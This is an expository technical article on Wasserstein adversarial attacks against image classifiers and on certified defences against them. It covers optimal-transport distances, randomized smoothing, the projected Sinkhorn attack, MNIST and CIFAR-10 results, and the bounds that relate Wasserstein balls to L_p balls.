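# Certified defences against Wasserstein adversarial attacks on images

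## Images as piles of intensity, and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Most research on adversarial examples measures the alteration pixel by pixel. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed treating the picture as a pile of light intensity and measuring the alteration by how much intensity moves and how far. This measure is called the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance.

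A certified defence is a classifier with a proof that, for a given image, no alteration below a stated size can change its prediction, including alterations nobody has thought of yet. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, built the first certified defence against Wasserstein attacks. It combines a definition from optimal transport with a voting procedure called randomized smoothing.

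### Threat models and norms

To prove that a classifier is safe against "small" changes, we must first define "small". A threat model does this by specifying which altered pictures an attacker may choose from, and it also specifies what the attacker knows. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, write the set of allowed pictures as a ball $\mathcal{B}_r(x)$ of radius $r$ around the clean picture $x$. Their attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and lacks only the random noise that the defender draws afresh for each query.

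The usual balls come from norms. Give every pixel a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let $\delta$ be the altered picture minus the original, a list with one number per pixel. Then:

- the $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$;
- the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$;
- the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

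According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an $L_2$ budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 on the common scale from 0 to 255, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The same budget in $L_1$ is only enough to change ten pixels by about 25 each. An $L_\infty$ budget limits each pixel separately, so a bound of 8 allows every pixel to change by 8 at once.

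Levine and Feizi call a rule of this kind an additive threat model. Additive models ignore where the pixels are. Suppose a thin white stroke on a black background moves one pixel to the side, clear of its old position. Some pixels go from white to black and an equal number from black to white. If the stroke moves to the far corner of the picture instead, the same numbers of pixels change by the same amounts, so every $L_p$ norm gives both changes the same size, even though a person would barely notice the one-pixel shift and would easily see the larger move. Non-additive threat models measure the change in some other way, such as by the angle of a rotation or by how much intensity moves and how far.

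### The Wasserstein distance between two pictures

Dividing each pixel value by the sum of all of them turns a picture into a pile, called a normalised image. Its values are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over pixel positions, and each value is that pixel's share of the picture's light. Normalising removes the original sum, called the total mass, so a picture and a copy at half the brightness become the same distribution and are at distance zero from each other. The total mass still matters for judging how large a change looks. If a white pixel has value 1 and the picture's pixel values sum to 100, a tenth of the intensity equals ten white pixels. In colour pictures, the attack of Wong and colleagues moves intensity only within a colour channel.

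Let $x$ and $y$ be two normalised images with $n$ pixels each. The Wasserstein distance between them is

$$W(x,y) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = y_j .$$

The matrix $\Pi$ is a transport plan. Its entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of intensity that moves from pixel $i$ of the first picture to pixel $j$ of the second, and the diagonal entry $\Pi_{ii}$ is the amount that stays at pixel $i$. The entry $C_{ij}$ of the cost matrix $C$ is the cost of moving one unit of intensity from $i$ to $j$. The first constraint requires the plan to distribute exactly the intensity $x_i$ that pixel $i$ starts with, and the second requires it to deliver exactly the intensity $y_j$ that pixel $j$ must end with. Many plans satisfy both constraints, and the distance is the lowest total cost among them.

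In the 1-Wasserstein distance, which both papers mainly use, $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the two pixel positions. The 2-Wasserstein version squares this distance, which penalises long moves disproportionately. Finding the optimal plan is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but a large one because $\Pi$ has $n^2$ entries. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, computing a single distance involves 614,656 unknowns. An attacker has to search the ball repeatedly, so Wong and colleagues needed a fast approximate method, the projected Sinkhorn iteration of their title.

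The Wasserstein radius is the largest Wasserstein distance allowed between the original image and the attacker's altered version. Wong and colleagues explain a radius of 0.1 as moving 10% of the image's intensity by one pixel. The same radius also allows moving 5% by two pixels, or 1% by ten.

A radius of 0.1 is too small to let an attacker shift a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Such a shift, with nothing falling off the edge, moves all of the intensity one pixel, so its Wasserstein distance is 1.0. No other transport plan gives a smaller total, because every plan has to move the picture's centre of mass one pixel. Wong and colleagues motivate the Wasserstein distance partly by its natural fit with translations, rotations and distortions. These changes do produce small distances relative to the number of pixels they alter, but a radius of 0.1 allows only a tenth of the movement in a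 one-pixel shift.

### Two ways to measure the ground

Moving intensity from one pixel to another is weighted by the distance between their positions, called the ground distance. If one pixel sits at row $i$, column $j$ and another at row $i'$, column $j'$, the $L_1$ ground distance counts steps along the grid, $|i-i'| + |j-j'|$. The $L_2$ ground distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{(i-i')^2 + (j-j')^2}$. Unlike the norms of the same names above, these distances depend only on the pixels' positions, not on their values.

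Wong and colleagues measured the changes made by their attack with the $L_2$ ground distance. Levine and Feizi use the $L_1$ distance for their certificate because it counts grid steps, which lets them describe any change as intensity moved between adjacent pixels. They call the space of these movements the flow domain. Comparing the certificate with the attack requires converting between the two distances.

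Let $a$ and $b$ be the horizontal and vertical gaps between two pixels. Then

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \;\le\; |a|+|b| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2} .$$

The right-hand inequality follows from squaring both sides. The left becomes $a^2 + b^2 + 2|a||b|$, and $2|a||b|$ never exceeds $a^2+b^2$ because their difference is $(|a|-|b|)^2$. The two distances are equal for moves along a row or a column. They differ by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ for moves along an exact diagonal, since moving to a diagonally adjacent pixel takes two grid steps but covers a straight-line distance of about 1.41.

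Every entry in the cost matrix obeys these inequalities, so the total cost of every transport plan does too, and so does the minimum over plans. An attacker whose $L_2$ budget is $\rho/\sqrt{2}$ therefore can't leave the $L_1$ ball of radius $\rho$. For example, a proof that covers an $L_1$ radius of 0.1 also covers an $L_2$ radius of about 0.071. Levine and Feizi divide all their certified radii by $\sqrt{2}$ for this reason. The conversion is safe, but it understates the radius by 29% against an attacker who moves intensity only along rows and columns.

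### Six pixels

Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of threat model with pictures of six pixels. The numbers are easiest to work out for a single row.

Shifting a row of alternating white and black pixels, $(1,0,1,0,1,0)$, one place to the right gives $(0,1,0,1,0,1)$. Every pixel has changed by the largest possible amount, so the $L_\infty$ size of the change is 1. After normalisation, each white pixel holds a third of the intensity, and each third moves one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = 1$.

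Another alteration starts with a row whose left half is white, $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$, and fades it to an even grey, 0.5 everywhere. Every pixel changes by 0.5, so in $L_\infty$ this alteration is half the size of the shift. But half of the intensity has to move from left to right, travelling three pixels on average. The Wasserstein distance is therefore $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, 50% more than for the shift, so the two measures rank the alterations in opposite orders.

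With six pixels the contrast is modest, because intensity can't move far. A fade of only 0.1 per pixel would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.3, well under the shift's distance of 1. The contrast grows with the width of the picture. In a row of 32 pixels, the width of an image in the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour photographs, the shift still has a distance of 1, while the full fade to grey moves half of the intensity by 16 pixels and has a distance of 8. Even a fade of 0.1 per pixel now has a distance of 1.6. So a Wasserstein ball and an $L_\infty$ ball can't replace each other. An $L_\infty$ ball large enough to include the shift has a radius of 1 and therefore contains every possible picture.

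### Accuracy under attack, and certificates

The quick way to judge a defence is to run an attack on every test picture and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. The resulting accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robustness, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the most one can say is that a specific attack was unable to find an adversarial example.

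Such estimates have a poor record. Wong and colleagues recall that other researchers broke many of the defences submitted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, before the review period ended. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, a stronger Wasserstein attack likewise cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 65.6% to 3.4% at the same radius. Adversarial training has held up better than most heuristic defences. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly, but this provides no proof of robustness.

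A certificate replaces the search with a proof. Zargarbashi and colleagues define it as a yes-or-no function of the picture, where a yes implies that

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \text{ in } \mathcal{B}_r(x),$$

with $f$ the classifier. A certificate of this kind is sound: a yes is never wrong. It need not be complete, and so a no may mean either that an adversarial example exists or that the method was too crude to rule one out. Complete methods, which settle the question either way, do exist, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values.

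The definition requires only that the classifier's answers agree with one another, not that they are correct, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" can be certified at any radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate at that radius. Levine and Feizi summarise their results by the median certified radius, the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. At any given radius, the share of pictures that stay correctly labelled under every possible attack lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attack. When these two numbers are far apart, either the proof is loose or the attack is weak, but it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

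A deployed classifier may receive a picture that an attacker has already changed, in which case the clean original isn't available to certify. Zargarbashi and colleagues instead certify the received picture over the reversed ball, which is the set of all originals from which the attacker could have reached it. The Wasserstein distance is symmetric for both ground distances, because moving intensity between two pixels covers the same distance in either direction, so the reversed ball is the same as the ordinary one. If the received picture has a certificate at the attacker's full radius, the clean original would therefore have got the same label.

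### Randomized smoothing

It is hard to prove anything directly about a large neural network. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using any existing classifier $f$, called the base classifier, to build a new one, $g$. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to the image and returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give the noisy version. The guarantees apply only to $g$, and $f$ may remain as fragile as before.

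The proof works because the noise clouds around two nearby pictures overlap heavily. If $f$ answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies of one picture, it can't answer "cat" on very few of the noisy copies of a close neighbour, since to a large extent they are the same noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues made this exact for Gaussian noise, in which each pixel receives an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the top label has probability at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, and an attacker shifts the picture by $\delta$. Among all the base classifiers consistent with that $p$, the worst one for the defender splits the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability of the top label after the attack is

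$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The label survives as long as this stays above one half, which means as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Since the bound holds for the worst case, it holds for every base classifier, whatever its architecture. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a top label at 90% gives an $L_2$ radius of 0.64, and one at 99% gives 1.16.

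Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on a much larger, fresh batch (100,000) and count the votes for that candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p$, a value that exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$ (0.1% in their experiments).
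4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius that the bound implies. Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses a fresh batch because a label may have won the first vote by luck, and reusing those votes would bias the bound in that label's favour. The procedure has barely changed since. *RRISE* (2026) uses it as a baseline, with the same test against one half, the Clopper–Pearson interval (a standard confidence bound for proportions) and between 500 and 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

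Abstentions count as failures because, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains, a picture that fails the test has no radius at the stated confidence, and leaving it out of the tally would overstate the guarantee. An attacker can also try to cause abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that an alteration just inside the certified radius may leave the top two labels almost tied, so that a classifier working from a limited number of votes keeps abstaining. Abstention is less of a problem on unaltered pictures. When Cohen and colleagues used smoothing only to predict labels on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% with 10,000.

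The main drawback is that certification takes many runs of the network, because the number of votes limits the radius that can be certified even when they all agree. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, 100 unanimous votes show that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of $1.5\sigma$. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises only to about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds in 2019, and in 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues still allow 2,000 runs of the network per picture for ordinary smoothing.

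More noise can give a larger certified radius, but it also destroys information the base classifier needs. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ labelled 67% of pictures correctly and was certified at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 for 49%. With $\sigma = 1$, it reached a radius of 3.0 for only 12% of pictures, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

The type of noise determines which threat model a certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise on the pixels certifies an $L_2$ ball and nothing beyond it, if only the base classifier's label probabilities are known. They suspected that other types of noise would work for other sets of alterations. Levine and Feizi found a type that works for the Wasserstein ball by randomising the movement of intensity between neighbouring pixels.

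### A different use of the same distance

Wasserstein distributional robustness has a similar name but a different subject. Its ball surrounds the whole data distribution, and moving probability means replacing some pictures in the dataset with others. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference. Such a ball limits the average change across all pictures, so an attacker may alter some heavily and leave the rest alone, and the guarantee concerns overall accuracy rather than any one picture. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes already robust networks against distributional attackers. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that ranking classifiers by the worst-case value of cross-entropy, the usual training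 loss, can place one with almost no robust accuracy ahead of one with perfect robust accuracy.

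## The first Wasserstein attack and the models it was tried on

Wong and colleagues presented their attack in June 2019 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They used projected gradient descent, the standard method for attacking image classifiers, but replaced the step that moves an altered image back into the ball of allowed images around the original. This step takes far more computation for a Wasserstein ball than for an $L_p$ ball, where it takes almost none, so the main technical problem was doing it quickly.

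### Projected gradient descent

A classifier's loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on a picture with a known label $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, in rounds of two steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of each pixel on it, and change every pixel by a fixed amount $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
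2. If the result $w$ lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest picture inside.

If $x$ is the clean picture and $x^{(t)}$ the altered picture after $t$ rounds, then

$$w = x^{(t)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla \ell(x^{(t)}, y)\big), \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{B}_r(x)} \|w - z\|_2^2 .$$

The second step is the projection. For an $L_\infty$ ball, the attacker clips each pixel to within $r$ of its original value. For an $L_2$ ball, the attacker shrinks the whole change until its length is $r$. Neither shortcut works for a Wasserstein ball, because a picture belongs to the ball only if some transport plan reaches it cheaply enough. The attacker therefore has to find the nearest picture $z$ and a plan $\Pi$ together:

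$$\min_{z,\,\Pi \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i,\quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} \le r .$$

For one MNIST digit, each projection must solve for the 784 pixels of $z$ as well as the 614,656 plan entries already needed to compute a single distance. General-purpose solvers can handle a problem of that size, but the attacker must solve a new one in every round. Attacking the 10,000 MNIST test digits for up to 200 rounds each takes as many as two million projections.

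### What entropy does to the problem

Wong and colleagues made the projection fast by solving a slightly different problem. They kept the constraints and changed the quantity to minimise to

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-z\|_2^2 + \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij} .$$

The new term is the negative of the plan's entropy. It is lowest when each pixel spreads its intensity evenly over many destinations. A larger value of the constant $\lambda$ brings the answer closer to the true projection but tends to require more iterations. The attack used 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

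The advantage is that the best plan now has a simple form. Attach a multiplier to each constraint: $\alpha_i$ for the intensity that leaves pixel $i$, $\beta_j$ for the intensity that arrives at pixel $j$, and $\psi \ge 0$ for the budget. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\, e^{\beta_j}, \qquad z_j = w_j - \frac{\beta_j}{\lambda} .$$

For an MNIST digit, 1,569 multipliers now determine all 614,656 entries of the plan. Substituting these expressions back leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, called the dual problem, which is to maximise

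$$g(\alpha,\beta,\psi) = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\beta\|_2^2 - \psi r + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i + \sum_j \beta_j w_j - \sum_{i,j} e^{\alpha_i} e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1} e^{\beta_j} .$$

This function is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and the attacker can maximise it by updating one group of multipliers at a time.

### The three updates

The Sinkhorn iteration was already a standard way to approximate the distance between two fixed images. It rescales the rows of the plan, then the columns, and repeats. In a projection, the second image isn't fixed and there is a budget, so Wong and colleagues changed the column update and added a third update. Below, $K_{ij}$ stands for $e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}$.

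**Rows.** The first update is the ordinary Sinkhorn one:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \log x_i - \log \sum_j K_{ij}e^{\beta_j} .$$

It rescales row $i$ of the plan so that pixel $i$ sends out exactly the intensity it started with.

**Columns.** The intensity arriving at pixel $j$ has to equal the value of that pixel in the projected picture, which means

$$e^{\beta_j}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i}K_{ij} = w_j - \frac{\beta_j}{\lambda} .$$

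Here $\beta_j$ appears both inside and outside an exponential, so logarithms alone can't isolate it. The Lambert function $W$, defined as the inverse of $y \mapsto y e^y$, can:

$$\beta_j \leftarrow \lambda w_j - W\!\Big(\lambda e^{\lambda w_j} \sum_i e^{\alpha_i}K_{ij}\Big) .$$

**Budget.** The multiplier $\psi$ acts as a price on movement, since a higher $\psi$ shrinks every plan entry in proportion to the exponential of its distance. No closed formula gives the best price, so the third update takes one step of Newton's method:

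$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \frac{\partial g/\partial\psi}{\partial^2 g/\partial\psi^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial\psi} = \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} - r, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\psi^2} = -\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2 .$$

If the current plan's transport cost exceeds $r$, the first derivative is positive and $\psi$ increases. If the transport cost is below $r$, $\psi$ decreases, and the attacker shortens the step where necessary to keep $\psi$ nonnegative.

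The attacker cycles through the three updates until $g$ changes by no more than about one part in 10,000, then computes the projected image as $z_j = w_j - \beta_j/\lambda$. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) reran the attack with the original settings in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* and found that a projection took on average 80 to 92 cycles for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10.

The entropy term uses up transport budget even on an evenly grey picture that is already inside the ball and needs no projection. The exact method would leave every pixel's intensity in place, but the regularised plan makes neighbouring pixels swap intensity, because swapping raises entropy. At $\psi = 4$, each pixel keeps about 92% of its intensity and sends 1.7% to each of its four nearest neighbours, at a total transport cost of 0.09. Every pixel gets back what it gave away, so the picture doesn't change,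 but the transport still counts against the budget. For any radius below about 1.9, the entropy term favours more swapping until the budget runs out.

Near an edge, the swaps no longer cancel. A bright pixel next to a dark one loses more than it gains, so the change traces the outline of the object. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the original images. Wu and colleagues attribute this to heavy entropy regularisation, since they could reproduce the effect by increasing it. With little regularisation, their attacks moved only a few pixels.

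### Five-by-five transport plans

Even with the faster iteration, each update processes $n^2$ pairs of pixels. Wong and colleagues reduced this by letting intensity move only within a 5 by 5 window centred on its starting pixel, so each pixel has at most 25 possible destinations. The transport plan for an MNIST image shrinks from 614,656 entries to 19,600, and the plan for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image shrinks from 1,048,576 to 25,600. The work then grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of its square.

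The attack remains valid with the window, because every plan that fits inside it is also an ordinary transport plan with the same transport cost, so the pictures it produces belong to the full Wasserstein ball. The window only limits the attacker's options. This matters little at small radii, where an attacker can't move much intensity very far even without the window. At a radius of 0.1, for example, only 3.3% of the intensity could move by three pixels. The restriction matters more at large radii. Hu, Salman and colleagues point out in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) that a 5 by 5 plan can't represent a shift of the picture by more than two pixels, however large the radius, and shifts were among the changes that the Wasserstein distance was supposed to capture.

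With the window, the attack is practical on a single graphics card. Hu and colleagues timed the 2019 version at 34 minutes on the whole MNIST test set.

### A radius that grows during the attack

Wong and colleagues started with a small ball around each picture and enlarged it during the search, rather than running a separate attack for every radius they wanted to report. On MNIST the radius began at 0.3 and grew by a factor of 1.1 every ten rounds. The search stopped when the network mislabelled the picture or after 200 rounds, when the radius was about 2. On CIFAR-10, where much smaller changes were enough, the radius began at 0.001 and grew by a factor of 1.17, reaching 0.53 after 400 rounds.

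A single run thus gives each picture the radius at which the attack first succeeded. The accuracy at radius 0.5, for example, is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the attack had not succeeded by that radius. The recorded radius is the size of the ball, which can differ a lot from the distance the picture moved. The attack was later shown to be weak for this reason. When Wu and colleagues checked it on MNIST with a radius of 0.5, the altered digits were on average only 0.11 away from the originals.

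### Four networks on MNIST

The first target was an ordinary convolutional network that labelled 98.9% of the clean test digits correctly. The attack fooled it on 50% of the digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. These radii are large, since a radius of 1 is enough to shift the entire digit by one pixel. Hu and colleagues got a similar result when they ran the same attack on a standard MNIST network, where it needed an average radius of 0.443 per digit.

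The second network rounded every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Rounding erases small changes to pixels that are nearly black or white, and people often regarded it as an easy defence against adversarial examples on MNIST. Against the Wasserstein attack, it was only marginally better than no defence. That makes sense, because an attacker who moves intensity at the edge of a stroke can push a pixel across the rounding threshold, and rounding then switches it fully from black to white or from white to black.

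The third network came with a certificate for $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), which shares three of its four authors with the Wasserstein paper, describes how to train such networks. During training, the developer computes an upper bound on the loss that any change inside the $L_\infty$ ball could cause, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound instead of the ordinary loss. On MNIST, the best single network trained this way had a proven error rate of at most 3.7% against every attack within 0.1. The third network was somewhat more robust to the Wasserstein attack than the ordinary network or the rounding defence, but the accuracy of all three fell to zero as the attack's radius grew.

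The fourth network had trained on Wasserstein adversarial examples, the first use of adversarial training against this threat. Here too, the attack used a growing radius. For each training digit, it started at a radius of 0.1 and multiplied it by 1.4 every five rounds, up to a maximum of about 2.1 after 50 rounds. The network then learned from whatever the attack had found, so each example was close to the smallest radius that currently fooled the network, and the examples became harder as the network improved. Training required up to 50 projections per picture on every pass through the data.

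Wu and colleagues later ran the 2019 attack on the ordinary network and the released version of the adversarially trained one, with the attack's original entropy setting and a fixed radius each time. The percentages are accuracy under attack.

| Wasserstein radius | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| 0.2 | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 90.5% |
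| 0.4 | 59.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 86.5% |

The training only slightly reduced accuracy on clean digits, where the released network scored 97.3%. It clearly worked against this particular attack, as the network still labelled 71% of the digits correctly at a radius of almost 1.3 in tests by Hu and colleagues.

### CIFAR-10

Colour photographs were far easier to attack. The ordinary network here was a ResNet18, a widely used design with 18 layers, which labelled 94.7% of clean test images correctly. Attacks with a radius of 0.01 fooled it on about a quarter of the images, and at a radius of 0.1 its accuracy was 3%.

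Part of the gap between the datasets comes from the total mass, which is much larger for a photograph than for a thin white digit on black. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows more movement of mass on CIFAR-10 in absolute terms, and the attacker can take that mass from many more non-black pixels.

Wong and colleagues attacked two other networks at the same radius. One was certified against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 2/255, or two steps on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. The other was trained with Wasserstein adversarial training, using a radius that grew from 0.01 to 0.38.

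| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at radius 0.1 | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 94.7% | 3% | 97% |
| Certified for $L_\infty$ at 2/255 | 66.3% | 61% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained | 80.7% | 76% | 6% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3% to 76% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 14 points. The 76% figure is less certain than the size of the improvement. Hu and colleagues measured 82% when they ran the 2019 attack on the adversarially trained network at almost the same radius, which is about the clean accuracy of the released version. The weights or the attack settings may have differed between the two tests.

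### The certified network that held up anyway

The network in the middle row of the table kept 92% of its correct answers under the Wasserstein attack, which makes it harder to argue that $L_p$ defences fail against such attacks. The network's certificate doesn't apply to the pictures this attack produces, because an attacker with a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 can change single pixels by far more than 2/255. The certificate is also hard to extend, because such certificates start from an interval for each pixel, and the intervals needed to contain a Wasserstein ball are too wide to be useful. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that an adversarial example exists, or that a given attack will find it.

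The result calls for some caution because the certified network mislabels a third of clean images, and the ones it gets right may be easy images that would be hard to attack on any network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary ResNet18 kept its correct answer under attack on only 3% of the test set. On at least 58% of the test images, the certified network was still correct under attack and the ResNet18 was not.

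The networks also differ in size and in training. The residual network in the 2018 paper has about 4.2 million weights, against roughly 11 million in a standard ResNet18. (Wong and colleagues may have attacked a different network in 2019, since the 2018 version was slightly more accurate, at 68.3%.) The training probably matters more than the size. Wong and colleagues observe in the 2018 paper that lowering the worst-case bound also penalises the weights, often so strongly that many of them become exactly zero. A network like that responds weakly to small changes of almost any kind, whether or not they stay inside the $L_\infty$ ball. This would explain both its robustness to an attack it was not trained against and its poor clean accuracy. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and no attack could lower that score. Separating the effect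 of training from that of size would require attacking a network of the same size with ordinary training.

The 61% is also only an upper bound on the network's true robustness, and probably a loose one, because the attack tends to use little of its budget. The same caveat applies to the adversarially trained network, which did better both on clean images and under attack.

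## Why L_p guarantees cover so little of a Wasserstein ball

Reusing networks already certified for $L_p$ balls would have been the easiest defence against Wasserstein attacks in 2019, but those certificates cover only extremely small Wasserstein balls. Any $L_p$ certificate covers some Wasserstein ball, because an altered image that is close enough to the original in Wasserstein distance is also close in every $L_p$ norm. For the certified CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues attacked at a radius of 0.1, the covered ball has a radius of about 0.000005.

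### From moved intensity to changed pixels

Take two normalised images $x$ and $y$ and an optimal transport plan $\Pi$ between them. Ignore the intensity that stays where it is. Write $o_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\Pi_{ij}$ for the amount that leaves pixel $i$, $a_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\Pi_{ji}$ for the amount that arrives there, and $T$ for the total amount that moves. Pixel $i$ then changes by $a_i-o_i$, and

$$\|y-x\|_1=\sum_i|a_i-o_i|\;\le\;\sum_i a_i+\sum_i o_i=2T\;\le\;2\,W(x,y).$$

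The factor of 2 appears because moved intensity counts once at the pixel it leaves and once at the pixel it reaches. The last step holds because two different pixels are at least one unit apart, so moving an amount $T$ contributes at least $T$ to the Wasserstein distance. Levine and Feizi prove this inequality for any $L_p$ ground distance. Adjacent pixels are one unit apart in all of them, so the factor of $\sqrt2$ between the $L_1$ and $L_2$ ground distances does not affect the inequality.

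They also give an example showing that the bound can't be improved. An image starts with all its intensity on one pixel, and half of it moves to an adjacent pixel. One value falls from 1 to 0.5 and the other rises from 0 to 0.5, so the $L_1$ change is 1, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

Bounds for the other two norms follow quickly. Both images sum to 1, so the gains and the losses balance, and each add up to half the $L_1$ change, which is at most $W$. No single pixel can gain more than all pixels gain together, or lose more than all of them lose, which gives

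$$\|y-x\|_\infty\le W(x,y).$$

For the $L_2$ norm, replace one factor in each squared change by the largest change of any pixel:

$$\|y-x\|_2^2\;\le\;\|y-x\|_\infty\,\|y-x\|_1\;\le\;2\,W(x,y)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|y-x\|_2\le\sqrt2\,W(x,y).$$

The half-and-half example reaches both limits too. Its $L_\infty$ change is 0.5 and its $L_2$ change is 0.71.

Statisticians knew the first inequality by 2002, when Gibbs and Su's *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* collected the known relations between ten ways of comparing probability distributions. One of these is the total variation distance, which equals half the $L_1$ change. On a finite set of points, the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation distance multiplied by the smallest gap between two points. On a pixel grid, that gap is 1. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) extends the relation to costs that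 are powers of the distance. The same bounds hold for the 2-Wasserstein cost because squaring a distance of at least 1 never makes it smaller.

Lellmann, Lorenz and colleagues (2014) point out in *Imaging with Kantorovich-Rubinstein discrepancy* that no such bound exists without a smallest gap between points. As two spots of light approach each other, the Wasserstein distance between them shrinks to zero, but their $L_1$ difference stays at 2 until they coincide.

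### The conversion rule

An $L_p$ certificate usually applies to the original pixel values, not to the normalised ones. Let $X$ be a picture with values from 0 to 1 and total mass $M$, and let $Y$ be an altered picture with the same total mass. Dividing both by $M$ divides every $L_p$ change by $M$ as well, so a Wasserstein radius of $\rho$ allows an $L_\infty$ change of at most $M\rho$, an $L_2$ change of at most $\sqrt2M\rho$ and an $L_1$ change of at most $2M\rho$. Reading these limits backwards gives the rule:

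- an $L_\infty$ certificate of radius $r$ covers a Wasserstein radius of $r/M$;
- an $L_2$ certificate of radius $r$ covers $r/(\sqrt2M)$;
- an $L_1$ certificate of radius $r$ covers $r/(2M)$.

The rule requires the attacker to keep the image's total mass fixed, because a dimmed copy of an image can be at Wasserstein distance zero from the original and still be far from it in every L_p norm.

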